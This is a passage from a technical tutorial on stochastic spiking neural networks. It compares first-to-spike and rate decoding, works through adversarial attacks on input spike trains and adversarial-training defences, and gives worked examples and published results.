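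Longer spike trains nearly eliminate silence, but ties remain. If the same two neurons run for 16 steps, the probability that neither fires falls below 0.00001. The correct neuron fires first with probability 0.615, the wrong one with probability 0.231, and they tie with probability 0.154. Running them for longer would barely change these probabilities.

In *Latency Coding for Efficient and Low-Latency Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Lu, Ding and Yu (2026) break ties in deep deterministic networks by choosing the neuron with the highest membrane potential just before the spike. They argue that this neuron would have reached the threshold first in continuous time. The argument does not apply to a GLM neuron, which has no fixed threshold, but a higher potential still means a higher firing probability. In the two-step example, this rule would give every tie to the correct neuron and raise the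 probability of a correct decision to 0.592.

One network that Lu and colleagues trained classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and needed an average of 1.00 time steps. The time of the first spike therefore carries almost no information, and the network in effect picks the class with the highest potential after one step.

A bigger danger is that a single stray spike can decide the result. *Hyperdimensional Decoding of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that assigning several output neurons to each class would prevent this. With one neuron per class, the risk grows with the number of classes. Suppose the correct neuron fires with probability 0.4 per step and nine wrong neurons fire with probability 0.02 each. The correct neuron then fires first, without a tie, only 67% of the time, however long the network runs. Rate decoding over 16 steps would be right about 99% of the time.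 To raise the first-to-spike figure to 96%, training would have to cut each wrong neuron's firing probability to 0.002.

### How the two objectives train the neurons

The gradient of the rate-decoding objective is the one for a single neuron: the input trace z(t) times y(t) − g(u(t)), summed over the steps. The first-to-spike gradient has a similar form. Let q(t) be p(t) divided by the sum of all p, which is the probability that the first spike comes at step t, given that the correct neuron fires first. Let h(t) be the sum of q from step t to the end. Bagheri and colleagues derive these gradients for the synaptic weights:

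correct neuron: Σₜ z(t)·[q(t) − h(t)·g(u_c(t))]

wrong neuron i: −Σₜ z(t)·h(t)·g(uᵢ(t))

The correct neuron's target, q(t), is computed from the network's current behaviour rather than set by hand to zero or one. The factor h(t) shrinks over time because a late step matters only if no neuron has fired before it.

In the two-neuron example, q is 0.676 at step 1 and 0.324 at step 2, and h is 1 at step 1 and 0.324 at step 2. The table gives the factor that multiplies the input trace at each step. A positive factor means training raises the firing probability.

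| Objective | Correct, step 1 | Correct, step 2 | Wrong, step 1 | Wrong, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate decoding, target 0, 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| First-to-spike | 0.28 | 0.19 | −0.20 | −0.06 |

The rate-decoding objective makes the correct neuron less likely to fire at step 1, even though a spike at that step would support the right answer. The first-to-spike objective makes that neuron more likely to fire at each step, with a stronger effect at the earlier one.

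The products in p(t) can become very small. If ten neurons each fire with probability 1/2 at every time step, p(16) is 2⁻¹⁶⁰, which is too small for a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Bagheri and colleagues therefore calculate each p(t) as a logarithm and rescale the values before they compute q.

### Why the first-to-spike objective is not concave

For any single step, log p(t) is a sum of terms of the form log g(u) and log(1 − g(u)), each concave in the parameters, so maximising it alone would be as easy as training for rate decoding. However, the logarithm of a sum of such probabilities need not be concave. The correct decision can be reached at different steps, and parameters between two good settings can give it a lower total probability than either setting does.

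In a simple example, the correct neuron has one input, which spikes at step 1. The network runs for two steps, and the wrong neuron almost never spikes. The correct neuron's potential is γ at step 1 and γ + w at step 2, where γ is the bias and w is the weight.

| Bias γ | Weight w | P(spike) at step 1 | P(spike) at step 2, if still silent | P(correct neuron fires first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.955 |
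| −3 | 6 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The neuron usually fires at once with the first setting and usually waits for the input spike with the second. At the third setting, halfway between them, a concave function would be at least as high as the average of its values at the two ends. The log-likelihood instead falls from −0.046 to −0.288, so it is not concave. The unknown time of the first spike therefore causes the same difficulty as the unknown spikes of a hidden neuron.

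Gradient ascent can therefore stop at a local maximum that depends on the initial weights. Bagheri and colleagues started from random weights between −1 and 1 and still matched the accuracy of rate decoding, so poor local maxima do not seem to have been a serious problem in their network, which had no hidden neurons.

### Accuracy and inference cost

In the 2017 study that introduced this objective, Bagheri and colleagues compared the two decoding rules on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each. They used rate encoding and 1,000 training images per digit, and ran tests with two digits (5 and 7), four digits (5, 7, 1 and 9) and all ten.

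They measured the computation needed to classify an image by counting additions and multiplications. This count grows with the number of steps and the number of input spikes per step. Rate decoding always runs for all T steps, while first-to-spike decoding stops at the first output spike. In the two-neuron example, at least one neuron fires with probability 0.52 per step, so when T is large, first-to-spike decoding takes 1.9 steps on average.

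When the networks had to tell 5s from 7s, rate decoding needed five times as many operations as first-to-spike decoding to reach 98.4% accuracy. First-to-spike decoding was also more accurate when the spike trains had only four steps. Bagheri and colleagues explain that rate decoding requires the correct neuron to fire consistently more often than the others, even though the input spikes arrive at random times. The target spike train may also have contributed, because over four steps it has only one spike (0001), so a single spike from a wrong neuron is enough for a tie.

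The fivefold saving is in operations, measured for one pair of digits at one level of accuracy, and the energy saved on a chip could be different. Babu and colleagues later trained first-to-spike networks on all ten digits, using all 60,000 training images. With eight time steps, accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network with the same layout. The ordinary network had only one weight per connection, while the spiking network could have up to eight. About 75% of the images needed no more than four steps. On a second task, recognising six physical activities from smartphone sensors, the spiking network reached 94.5% and the ordinary one 96.3%.

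In the grid task, Rosenfeld and colleagues compared their first-to-spike network with a deterministic spiking network that used rate decoding. The deterministic network needed ten times as many time steps and more than ten times as many spikes to perform as well. The first-to-spike network kept an advantage when both had one weight per connection, and they attribute most of the gain to the decision rule. But they built the deterministic network by converting a trained ordinary network, so the training method could also explain part of the difference.

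## Attacks that search for damaging input spikes

An attacker can use the same log-likelihood that guides training. Bagheri and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole network and edits the input spike trains after encoding. The attacker chooses a wrong class and then changes one input spike at a time, each time making the change that most increases the likelihood of that class.

### The greedy attack

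Let L(x, c′) be the log-likelihood of class c′ for the input spikes x. The attacker computes L for every wrong class and targets the class with the lowest value. Under rate decoding, raising L for this class makes its neuron more likely to produce the regular target spike train and every other neuron, including the correct class's neuron, more likely to stay silent. Under first-to-spike decoding, raising L makes the target class's neuron more likely to fire first.

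Under rate decoding in a network without feedback kernels, the values of L for two classes differ only in the potentials at the target's spike times, which are steps 4, 8, 12 and 16. The least likely class is therefore the one whose neuron has the lowest total potential at those steps.

Once the target is fixed, the attacker tries every permitted change to a single entry of the input and computes L for each altered input. The attacker keeps the best change and repeats the search from there. An add attack may only turn zeros into ones, a remove attack may only turn ones into zeros, and a flip attack may do both. The budget limits the Hamming distance, which is the number of entries in which the altered input differs from the original:

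d(x, x_adv) = Σⱼ Σₜ 1[ xⱼ(t) ≠ x_adv,ⱼ(t) ] ≤ ε·N·T

N is the number of pixels, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With 256 pixels and 16 time steps, the input has 4,096 entries, each a possible change to test in every round. Ten rounds therefore take at most 40,960 evaluations of L, whereas testing every possible set of ten changes would take about 3.6 × 10²⁹. The attacker can save more time by searching only the first few time steps.

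Two properties of the GLM neuron reduce the work further. Changing one input spike only adds known kernel values to later potentials or subtracts them, so the attacker does not have to recompute the potentials. An input spike also acts after a delay of at least one step, so the 256 entries at step 16 cannot affect the output. Under time encoding, a black pixel sends its only spike at step 16, so removing that spike has no effect.

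This attack is a greedy search on the likelihood. It never takes a derivative with respect to the input, so it is not a gradient attack. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, class it as trial and error and criticise the amount of computation it needs, which is one forward pass per candidate in every round, whereas a gradient attack needs one forward and one backward pass. The greedy search may also miss the best set of changes, because the best pair may not include the best single change.

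### The gradient with respect to an input spike

The attack requires this much computation because of its search method, not the model. A GLM network without hidden neurons has an exact gradient with respect to its input, which an attacker could use to rank all the candidates at once.

To define this gradient, let each entry xⱼ(t′) take any value between 0 and 1. The entry contributes to the potential of output neuron i at a later step t with the coefficient aⱼᵢ(t − t′), the value of the synaptic kernel at that delay. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the potential is again y − g, so under rate decoding

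∂L/∂xⱼ(t′) = Σᵢ Σ_{t>t′} aⱼᵢ(t − t′)·(yᵢ(t) − g(uᵢ(t)))

where yᵢ is the train that the target class prescribes for neuron i. Training uses the same differences y − g but multiplies them by input traces, where the attacker multiplies them by kernel values. If the entry is 0, the gradient is the predicted gain from adding a spike. If it is 1, the predicted gain from removing the spike is minus the gradient.

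The neuron in the earlier worked example outputs 0, 1, 0 with probability 0.525. The first spike on input 1 affects only the potential at step 2, with a weight of 2, and y − g at that step is 0.269. The gradient is therefore 0.54, which gives an estimated change in log-likelihood of −0.54 if the spike is removed. The actual change is −1.00, because the potential falls from 1 to −1 and the probability of the output train falls to 0.193.

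Suppose this neuron belongs to the correct class. Under rate decoding, an attacker who targets another class wants it to stay silent, so the attacker tries to raise the probability of the output 0, 0, 0. The table lists all the single changes that have an effect, with the gradient's estimate of the change in log-likelihood and the true change.

| Change to the input | 0 1 0, predicted | 0 1 0, true | 0 0 0, predicted | 0 0 0, true |
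|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove input 1's spike at step 1 | −0.54 | −1.00 | +1.46 | +1.00 |
| Add a spike on input 2 at step 1 | −0.27 | −0.38 | +0.73 | +0.62 |
| Add a spike on input 1 at step 2 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.57 |
| Remove input 2's spike at step 2 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.19 |

The greedy attack removes input 1's first spike, which raises the probability of silence from 0.173 to 0.471. In the next round it adds a spike on input 2 at step 1, which raises the probability to 0.567. The gradient gives the right order in both cases here, although its predictions are fairly inaccurate.

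### An upper limit on the attacker's gain

All the errors in the table go in the same direction: the true change is always lower than the predicted one. This follows from the concavity that makes training easy. The log-likelihood is concave in the potentials, and the potentials are linear in the input entries as well as in the weights. The output trains are fixed, so the feedback terms are constants. L is therefore concave in the relaxed inputs, and a concave function never rises above its tangent. For any set of changes p,

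L(x + p) ≤ L(x) + Σⱼ Σₜ pⱼ(t)·∂L/∂xⱼ(t)

An attacker who can make k changes can therefore raise L by at most the sum of the k largest positive predicted gains. For the two changes above, this limit is 1.46 + 0.73 = 2.19, and the actual gain is 1.19. If no single change has a positive predicted gain, no set of changes can raise L.

The gradient overestimates the gain by at most Σ(Δu)²/8, where Δu is the shift in each potential, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4. Removing input 1's first spike shifts one potential by 2, so the error is at most 0.5; in the table it is 0.46. The ranking is most reliable when a single input spike shifts the potentials only slightly.

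An attacker could use the upper limit to speed up the greedy search without changing its result. The attacker would test candidates in descending order of predicted gain and stop once the best true gain so far exceeds every remaining prediction. In the example, the top candidate's true gain is 1.00 and the next candidate's is at most 0.73, so one test is enough.

Concavity also lets a defender calculate a tighter limit by maximising L over all relaxed inputs within the budget. Gradient methods can find the global maximum, and no real attack on those input spikes can exceed it. Neuroscientists rely on similar concavity to decode spike trains. *Adult-born granule cells improve stimulus encoding and discrimination in the dentate gyrus* describes how to reconstruct a stimulus from the spikes of several neurons by maximising a log-probability that is concave in the stimulus.

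These limits apply to the likelihood of one prescribed output pattern. The network can choose the wrong class without producing that pattern, so a low limit on L does not prove that the decision is safe.

The gradient has a similar form under first-to-spike decoding. The term q(t) − h(t)·g(u(t)) replaces y − g for the target's neuron, and −h(t)·g(u(t)) replaces it for every other neuron, with q and h computed for the target class. The first-to-spike objective is not concave, so the gradient can also underestimate the gain. In the earlier two-step example, a neuron with a potential of 0 at both steps fires first with probability 0.75. If a change to the input raises one potential by 3 and lowers the other by 3, the gradient predicts no gain, but the true probability rises to 0.955, an increase of 0.24 in log probability.

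### Why randomness does not hinder this attacker

Although the neurons fire randomly, the attacker can calculate L and its gradient exactly and does not need to average over simulated output spikes. Each GLM neuron's potential depends on the input spikes and on its own past spikes. Under rate decoding, the likelihood fixes those past spikes at their target values. Under first-to-spike decoding, the only output history that matters is one with no spikes. The situation would change if the network had hidden neurons, because the attacker would not know their spikes.

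Because the decision itself is still random, an altered input may lead to the right answer by chance. The attacker can make a wrong answer more likely but can't guarantee one on any given run.

Rate encoding offers no protection either, because the attacker edits the spikes after the encoder has drawn them. Only an attacker who alters the image has to act before the draw. If the pixel of brightness 0.8 spiked at steps 2, 5 and 6, the attacker sees those spikes and can delete any of them. If the image were presented again, the encoder would draw different spikes, and the attacker would run the search again on those.

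### What the attack did to digit classifiers

Bagheri and colleagues tested the attack on USPS, a set of 16 × 16-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their main experiments used the digits 1, 5, 7 and 9, with 16 time steps and no defence. They varied ε from 0 to 0.012, which lets the attack change up to 49 of the 4,096 entries.

For comparison, they also added, removed or flipped spikes at random. Accuracy fell much further under adversarial changes than under the same number of random ones, and even a few adversarial changes reduced it substantially. Flip attacks did the most damage, as one would expect, since they can either add or remove spikes.

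First-to-spike decoding withstood add and flip attacks better than rate decoding, but it was more vulnerable to remove attacks. Bagheri and colleagues attribute its resilience to the fact that many output patterns satisfy its objective. They say it is vulnerable to remove attacks because removing well-chosen input spikes can stop the correct neuron from firing.

The attack differs between the two decoding rules, which complicates the comparison. The attack on first-to-spike decoding maximises the probability of the event that decides the class, while the attack on rate decoding maximises the probability of one exact pattern, even though many other patterns would also produce the wrong answer. A better-designed attack on rate decoding might therefore do more damage, which would widen the advantage of first-to-spike decoding under add and flip attacks but could narrow or reverse its disadvantage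 under remove attacks.

The choice of encoding had a clearer effect. With first-to-spike decoding, time encoding was much less robust than rate encoding. Bagheri and colleagues attribute this to time encoding using only one spike per pixel, which an attacker can remove with a single deletion.

A smaller experiment used only the digits 5 and 7, eight time steps and rate decoding. Flipping ten of the 2,048 input entries reduced accuracy to 45% under rate encoding, which is worse than guessing between the two digits. Five flips reduced it to 34.2% under time encoding, even though they can delete at most 2% of the 256 input spikes. Training on attacked inputs raised both figures considerably.

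These results probably understate the vulnerability of the undefended networks, because the attacks targeted the least likely class, which is usually difficult to force. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer could target the second most likely class instead. In experiments on deterministic networks, Liang and colleagues found that forcing a particular class took larger changes than causing any error and usually succeeded less often. However, the 2018 experiments cover one small dataset and networks with a single layer of weights, so they are weak evidence of how many flips a larger network would withstand.

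### Turning surrogate gradients into spikes

In a deterministic network, every output spike train has probability 0 or 1, so an attacker has no useful likelihood to optimize. Attackers usually use a surrogate gradient instead, which creates two difficulties when the input consists of spikes. The gradient has a continuous value for each input entry, but the attacker can only switch an entry between 0 and 1. The gradient can also be zero for the entire input.

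Liang and colleagues addressed both problems in an early attack on deep LIF networks. In each round, the attacker computes the surrogate gradient of the loss for every pixel and time step, rescales its absolute values to between 0 and 1, and uses them as the probabilities of selecting each entry. This random selection keeps the number of changes small, and in one test it discarded more than 96% of the non-zero entries. The sign of the gradient determines whether a selected entry should gain or lose a spike, and the attacker ignores impossible changes, such as adding a spike where there already is one.

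If the whole gradient is zero, the attacker instead flips each entry with a small probability, hoping to reach an input where the gradient is useful again. Liang and colleagues recommend a probability of 0.05.

They tested the method on N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS, versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera. The camera emits a spike whenever a pixel's brightness changes, so its output needs no encoder. The table shows how many of 500 inputs had an all-zero gradient in the first round, along with the attack's success rates. "Any error" counts every wrong answer as a success, while "chosen class" counts only answers that match the class the attacker wanted.

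| Data | Training loss | All-zero gradients | Success, any error | Success, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Squared error | 130 | 97.4% | 99.4% |
| N-MNIST | Cross-entropy | 256 | 90.1% | 16.8% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Squared error | 41 | 100% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Cross-entropy | 32 | 100% | 83.0% |

The N-MNIST network trained with cross-entropy looks robust against targeted attacks, which try to make the network output a chosen class. Liang and colleagues traced such failed attacks to a "trap" region where the gradient vanishes and random flips do not restore it. They raised the firing threshold of the second-to-last layer while computing the attack, then tested the result on the unchanged network. For attacks that change pixels in ordinary images, this raised the targeted success rate from 48% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10 to about 100% on both, so the networks had seemed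 robust only because the surrogate gradient had failed.

The all-zero gradients occur because Liang and colleagues used a rectangular surrogate, which is zero for every neuron whose potential is not close to the threshold. In a GLM neuron, y − g is never exactly zero, so an attacker still gets a signal from neurons far from the threshold.

### Moving spikes without adding or deleting any

*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack in which the attacker may only move existing spikes to other time steps at the same pixel. The number of spikes at each pixel stays the same, so a monitor that counts spikes cannot detect the change. Such changes are also plausible because event cameras have small timing errors of their own.

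Yu and colleagues set separate limits on the size of any one spike's shift, the sum of all shifts, and the number of spikes moved.

Their attack learns a probability for each possible new time of every input spike. It then makes the moves in order of probability, highest first, skipping any move to an occupied time step and stopping when the budget runs out. The network receives the resulting valid, discrete input, but the backward pass uses a blurred version in which each spike is spread over its possible times, because the discrete placement has no useful derivative. The attack repeats this for 20 or 40 rounds, using surrogate gradients inside the network.

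Yu and colleagues divided each recording into ten time steps and attacked only inputs that the network had classified correctly. When every spike could move by at most one step, the attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of inputs, across three datasets and several deep architectures. On DVS-Gesture, a set of event-camera recordings of 11 hand gestures, moving 4,000 spikes (about 2.5% of them) fooled three networks on 98.5% to 99.2% of inputs. With 1,000 moves, success ranged from 28% to 56%.

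These figures are for binary inputs, which record only whether a pixel spiked during a time step. Inputs that record the number of spikes per step were harder to attack. For one convolutional network on DVS-Gesture, attacks using 4,000 moves succeeded on 98.9% of the binary inputs and 67.4% of the inputs with counts, although clean accuracy was about 95% for both. Yu and colleagues argue that the network processes counts more smoothly, so the same shift in time changes its internal potentials less.

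They also compared their attack with two that add and delete spikes. SpikeFool computes continuous changes and rounds them to spikes, and PDSG-SDA uses a surrogate gradient that adapts to the network's membrane potentials. The table gives success rates for the same convolutional network on binary DVS-Gesture inputs.

| Attack | Budget 1,000 | Budget 2,000 | Budget 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving spikes | 55.8% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
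| SpikeFool | 14.9% | 18.9% | 25.5% |
| PDSG-SDA | 52.9% | 67.1% | 85.0% |

The budgets are not quite equal, because the comparison counts a move as one change although it alters two entries. At equal Hamming distance, the lead over PDSG-SDA largely disappears, with 2,000 moves succeeding on 87.2% of inputs and 4,000 additions or deletions on 85.0%. On CIFAR10-DVS, PDSG-SDA was stronger even without this correction, with 62% success against 26% for moves at a budget of 1,000.

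SpikeFool can add and delete spikes, so it could have reproduced any set of 1,000 moves with at most 2,000 changes. Yet 1,000 moves fooled the network on 55.8% of inputs, while SpikeFool fooled it on only 25.5% with 4,000 changes. SpikeFool's search therefore missed many damaging changes, and a defender who had tested the network with SpikeFool alone would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

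Yu and colleagues do not claim that their attack finds the worst possible moves either, because there are far too many combinations to check.

### Checking every candidate

An exhaustive check is feasible for a single small move. In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) tested every way of moving one spike by one 5-millisecond step in 100 recordings of spoken words, which a model of the inner ear had converted to spikes. This required 725,070 runs of a trained deterministic network. The test resembles the first round of the greedy attack, except that each candidate is a move rather than a flip, and Dikmen recorded every outcome, not just the most damaging one.

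The network classified 84 of the recordings correctly before any change. For 13 of these, at least one move caused an error, and five recordings accounted for 93% of the harmful moves. A randomly chosen move raised expected accuracy slightly, from 84.0% to 84.5%, because some moves corrected existing errors.

The complete record shows how well a surrogate gradient finds the harmful moves. Dikmen ranked each recording's moves by predicted effect, once using only the runner-up class and once using all the rival classes and their distance from the decision. The table shows how many of the 13 vulnerable recordings each method found.

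| Moves tested in total | Random order (expected) | Gradient, runner-up | Gradient, all rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 3.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8,400 | 7.6 | 7 | 8 |
| 84,000 | 10.3 | 11 | 11 |

The gradient was hardly better than chance. At the middle budget, a simpler strategy of testing random moves only on the quarter of recordings with the narrowest lead for the winning class did better, finding 9.4 of the 13 vulnerable recordings on average. It missed one recording entirely, because its lead was wide and only one of its 6,941 moves caused an error. The runner-up gradient ranked that move 781st. For two other recordings, the first harmful move ranked 4,509th and 5,612th, and finding all 13 vulnerable recordings by following the gradient's ranking would have required 73% of the full search.

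These rankings used one gradient, computed on the unaltered input, and an attack that recomputes it after each change might do better. Even so, the poor ranking of single moves is a reason for caution about surrogate gradients in deep networks. In a single-layer GLM network under rate decoding, the attacker can bound the gradient's error in advance and can still find the best single change exactly, whereas the surrogate gradient of a deep deterministic network has no such guarantee.

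## Adversarial training

A defender can run an attack during training and teach the network to classify the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote this idea, adversarial training, as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_x′ J(x′, c; θ) ]

Here θ stands for all the network's parameters, J is the loss for the correct class c, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is taken over every altered input x′ that the attacker's budget allows. The defender looks for parameters that keep the loss low even on the worst of these inputs. Finding the exact worst case is rarely feasible, so the defender trains on inputs produced by an actual attack, and the network learns to resist only what that attack can find.

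### The 2018 algorithm

Bagheri and colleagues used their greedy spike attack for the inner step. Each training iteration has three parts:

1. Take a training example with input spikes x and label c.
2. Run the greedy attack with the current parameters to get the altered input x_adv.
3. Update the parameters by θ ← θ + η·∇L(x_adv, c), where η is the learning rate.

The update is the ordinary likelihood step towards the true label, but uses x_adv instead of x. Because the parameters keep changing, training has to rerun the attack from scratch each time an example comes up.

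For example, the correct output of the neuron in the earlier worked example is 0, 1, 0. An attacker allowed one flip removes the first spike on input 1. Without that spike, input 1 has no trace at any step that matters, so the gradient for its weight is zero. The gradient for the bias rises from −0.018 on the original input to 0.444 on the attacked one. The table shows the probability of the correct output after one full gradient step on either the original or the attacked input.

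| Parameters | Original input | Attacked input |
|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| After an ordinary step | 0.561 | 0.192 |
| After an adversarial step | 0.500 | 0.225 |

The ordinary step raises the weight of input 1, so the neuron depends even more on a spike that the attacker can delete. The adversarial step does not change that weight and makes the neuron more likely to fire without the spike, but slightly worse on the original input.

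### What the inner attack optimizes

In the min-max formula, the attacker maximizes the loss for the true label and the defender minimizes it. In the 2018 algorithm, the attacker instead raises the likelihood of the least likely wrong class, while the defender raises the likelihood of the true class. When there are only two classes, the least likely wrong class is the other one, but the attacker and defender still optimize different quantities.

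In rate decoding over eight steps with the target pattern 0001 0001, every output neuron should be silent at steps 1–3 and 5–7, whichever class is the target. In a network without feedback kernels, a flip whose only effect is to quieten the neurons at those steps raises the likelihoods of both classes equally. The attacker can therefore waste part of the budget on changes that make the true label's pattern more likely.

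An attacker could also lower the true label's likelihood directly, but might do so by making the correct neuron fire at extra steps, which strengthens the correct decision even though it breaks the exact spike pattern.

The difference between the two log-likelihoods avoids both problems, because without feedback kernels it depends only on the potentials at the target's spike times:

L(x, c′) − L(x, c) = [u_c′(4) − u_c(4)] + [u_c′(8) − u_c(8)]

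The potentials are linear in the input spikes, so each flip changes this difference by a fixed amount, regardless of the other flips. An attacker could so find the best ten flips by ranking all possible flips once, and adversarial training with this attack would take much less computation.

### The cost of the search

With 256 pixels and eight time steps, the greedy attack has 2,048 positions to test in each round. Ten flips therefore take up to 20,480 likelihood evaluations per training example, before the single gradient step that ordinary training also needs. Bagheri and colleagues trained for up to 200 passes through the data, which could mean about 4.1 million evaluations per image.

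They reduced the computation by letting the attacker used in training change only the first T_A time steps. With five flips, the search takes up to 10,240 evaluations for T_A = 8 and 1,280 for T_A = 1.

Büchel, Lenz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* that brute-force searches of this kind scale badly because the number of queries grows exponentially with input size. The growth is exponential for an exhaustive search but not for the greedy one, although the greedy search is still too slow for large inputs. An event-camera recording with 128 × 128 pixels, two kinds of event (brighter and darker) and ten time steps has 327,680 positions, so a greedy attack with 4,000 flips would need about 1.3 billion evaluations for one training example.

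### Results on two digits

Bagheri and colleagues tested adversarial training on the USPS digits 5 and 7, with eight time steps and rate decoding. At test time, the attacker could change all eight steps.

| Encoding | Flips in the test | Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10 | Ordinary | 45% |
| Rate | 10 | Adversarial, 10 flips | 87% |
| Time | 5 | Ordinary | 34.2% |
| Time | 5 | Adversarial, 5 flips in the first step only | 60.3% |
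| Time | 5 | Adversarial, 5 flips in any step | 77.5% |

Under time encoding, training with the restricted attack gave 26 of the 43 percentage points gained with the unrestricted attack, using an eighth of the search. Only the brightest pixels spike at the first step in this encoding. The restricted attack can delete those spikes or add false ones for darker pixels, and training against these changes evidently also helped against changes at later steps.

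Adversarial training also helped when the test used a different number of flips than training did, and training with more flips made the networks more robust. Networks trained on flips also withstood remove attacks, but this is a mild test because every removal is also a flip.

The gains are large, but they come from a small experiment in which the network has no hidden layer and guessing between two classes would be right about half the time. The training and test attacks also use the same greedy search and rule for choosing a target class. A network can learn to resist one search and still fail under another, as Tramèr and colleagues found with an image classifier trained on one-step attacks. Bagheri and colleagues also did not train a deterministic network in the same way, so their results cannot show whether random firing contributed to the robustness.

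### Cheaper attacks for deep deterministic networks

In deep deterministic networks, adversarial training usually defends against changes to pixels. The inner attack is FGSM or PGD with surrogate gradients, and each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through every layer and time step. Much of the research has therefore focused on reducing the computation the inner attack requires.

*HIRE-SNN* (Kundu, Pedram and Beerel, 2021) generates altered images without adding training time. It splits the time steps into equal periods, usually two, and updates the weights after each one. The backward pass that computes the weight update also computes the gradient for each pixel, which is used to change the image for the next period. With six time steps and two periods, the network trains on two versions of each image, for three steps each.

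On CIFAR-10, this network classified 87.5% of clean images correctly, 38.0% under FGSM and 9.1% under seven steps of PGD, both at 8/255. Ordinary training gave 87.9%, 35.5% and 5.3%. The gain under PGD is small, at 3.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, random noise of similar size gave no noticeable benefit, so the direction of the changes matters.

The inner attack is weak, which may partly explain the small gain. The changes in the first period are left over from the previous batch of images. In the published settings, the step size equals the limit on the change, so if a pixel's leftover change has the wrong sign, the next update only brings it back to zero.

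In *SNN-RAT*, Ding, Bu and colleagues combine training on one-step attacks with a penalty on the weights. Each batch of images gets one of four attacks, with perturbations of up to 2/255. The attack is either FGSM or RFGSM, and its gradient comes from either the full sequence of time steps or average firing rates. Using average rates takes about a third as long as using the full sequence.

The penalty limits how much each layer can amplify a change in its input spikes. The change in a spike can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the largest amplification by a layer with weight matrix W is

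Λ = max ‖Ws‖ / ‖s‖, over all non-zero vectors s with entries −1, 0 and 1

For a single neuron with weights 3 and 1, Λ is 3. If the inputs could change by any real amount, the maximum would be √10, or about 3.16. The latter is the largest singular value of W, which is never smaller than Λ and is easier to control. After every update, Ding and colleagues therefore apply

W ← W − β·(W·Wᵀ·W − W)

with a small β. This changes each singular value σ to σ − β(σ³ − σ), so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow.

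The penalty does not guarantee robustness. Ding and colleagues prove a bound on the change in a layer's output spikes, but the bound has a second term that remains even when the input does not change. They describe their estimate of this term as very loose. Their experiments suggest that the altered images matter more than the penalty. The table gives accuracy for an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10.

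| Training | Clean | Seven steps of PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.06% | 0.04% |
| Penalty only | 91.09% | 0.85% |
| Mixed attacks only | 92.04% | 16.63% |
| Both | 90.74% | 21.16% |

### A common baseline

These methods used different networks and numbers of time steps, so their results are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-16, the 16-layer network described earlier, in three ways on CIFAR-10, with four time steps each time. Their adversarial training uses two steps of PGD at 2/255 for each image, and their regularized version adds the penalty from *SNN-RAT*. The test attacks use PGD at 8/255, and the column headings give the number of steps.

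| Training | Clean | PGD10 | PGD20 | PGD40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 91.32% | 17.45% | 14.41% | 12.93% |
| Regularized adversarial | 91.44% | 19.81% | 16.24% | 14.18% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about two percentage points and raises accuracy under PGD10 from zero to between 17% and 20%. The regularized network still misclassifies four out of five attacked images, and more attack steps lower its accuracy further. One likely reason for the low accuracy is that the attack used in testing can change each pixel four times as much as the attack used in training.

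### Starting from a robust conventional network

Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, found that spiking networks became unstable to train with larger changes to the input, which should otherwise improve robustness. They therefore do most of the adversarial training on a conventional network, where it is more stable and takes less computation, and then convert that network into a spiking one.

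The conversion keeps the weights and replaces each conventional neuron with a spiking one. A calibration run records each layer's inputs and sets the layer's threshold near the top of their range. Özdenizci and Legenstein then lower all the thresholds so that more spikes pass through the network, and fine-tune the weights and thresholds on one-step attacks at 2/255. The fine-tuning loss combines the usual classification loss on the clean image with a penalty for any difference between the outputs for the clean and altered images.

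They tested their networks with many surrogate gradients and counted an image as misclassified if any resulting attack succeeded. With seven steps of PGD, this stricter test lowered the accuracy of the *SNN-RAT* network from 21.16% to 13.47%. With 40 steps, its accuracy was 9.45%, compared with 19.20% for their best converted network, which also had slightly higher clean accuracy (91.39% against 90.74%).

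Most of this robustness comes from the conventional network. When Özdenizci and Legenstein applied the same fine-tuning to a conventional network that had been trained without adversarial training, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 0.74%, compared with 19.65% when they started from an adversarially trained network. Training a spiking network from scratch with the same kind of loss gave 6.70%.

Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, extended the method to networks with most of their connections removed. Before the conversion, they choose which connections to keep based on how much each contributes to accuracy under attack. The table compares 16-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the weights removed, under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 with several surrogate gradients.

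| Method | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion and fine-tuning | 89.5% | 26.1% |
| Training from scratch, random connections | 87.4% | 11.9% |
| Training from scratch, the conventional network's connections | 88.2% | 9.7% |

Copying the connections without their weights gave no advantage under attack over using random connections, so the robustness seems to come from the weights. Conversion took 24.5 hours, compared with 40.6 for training from scratch. However, Schmolli and colleagues trained the conventional network on additional images with machine-generated labels, which may explain part of its lead.

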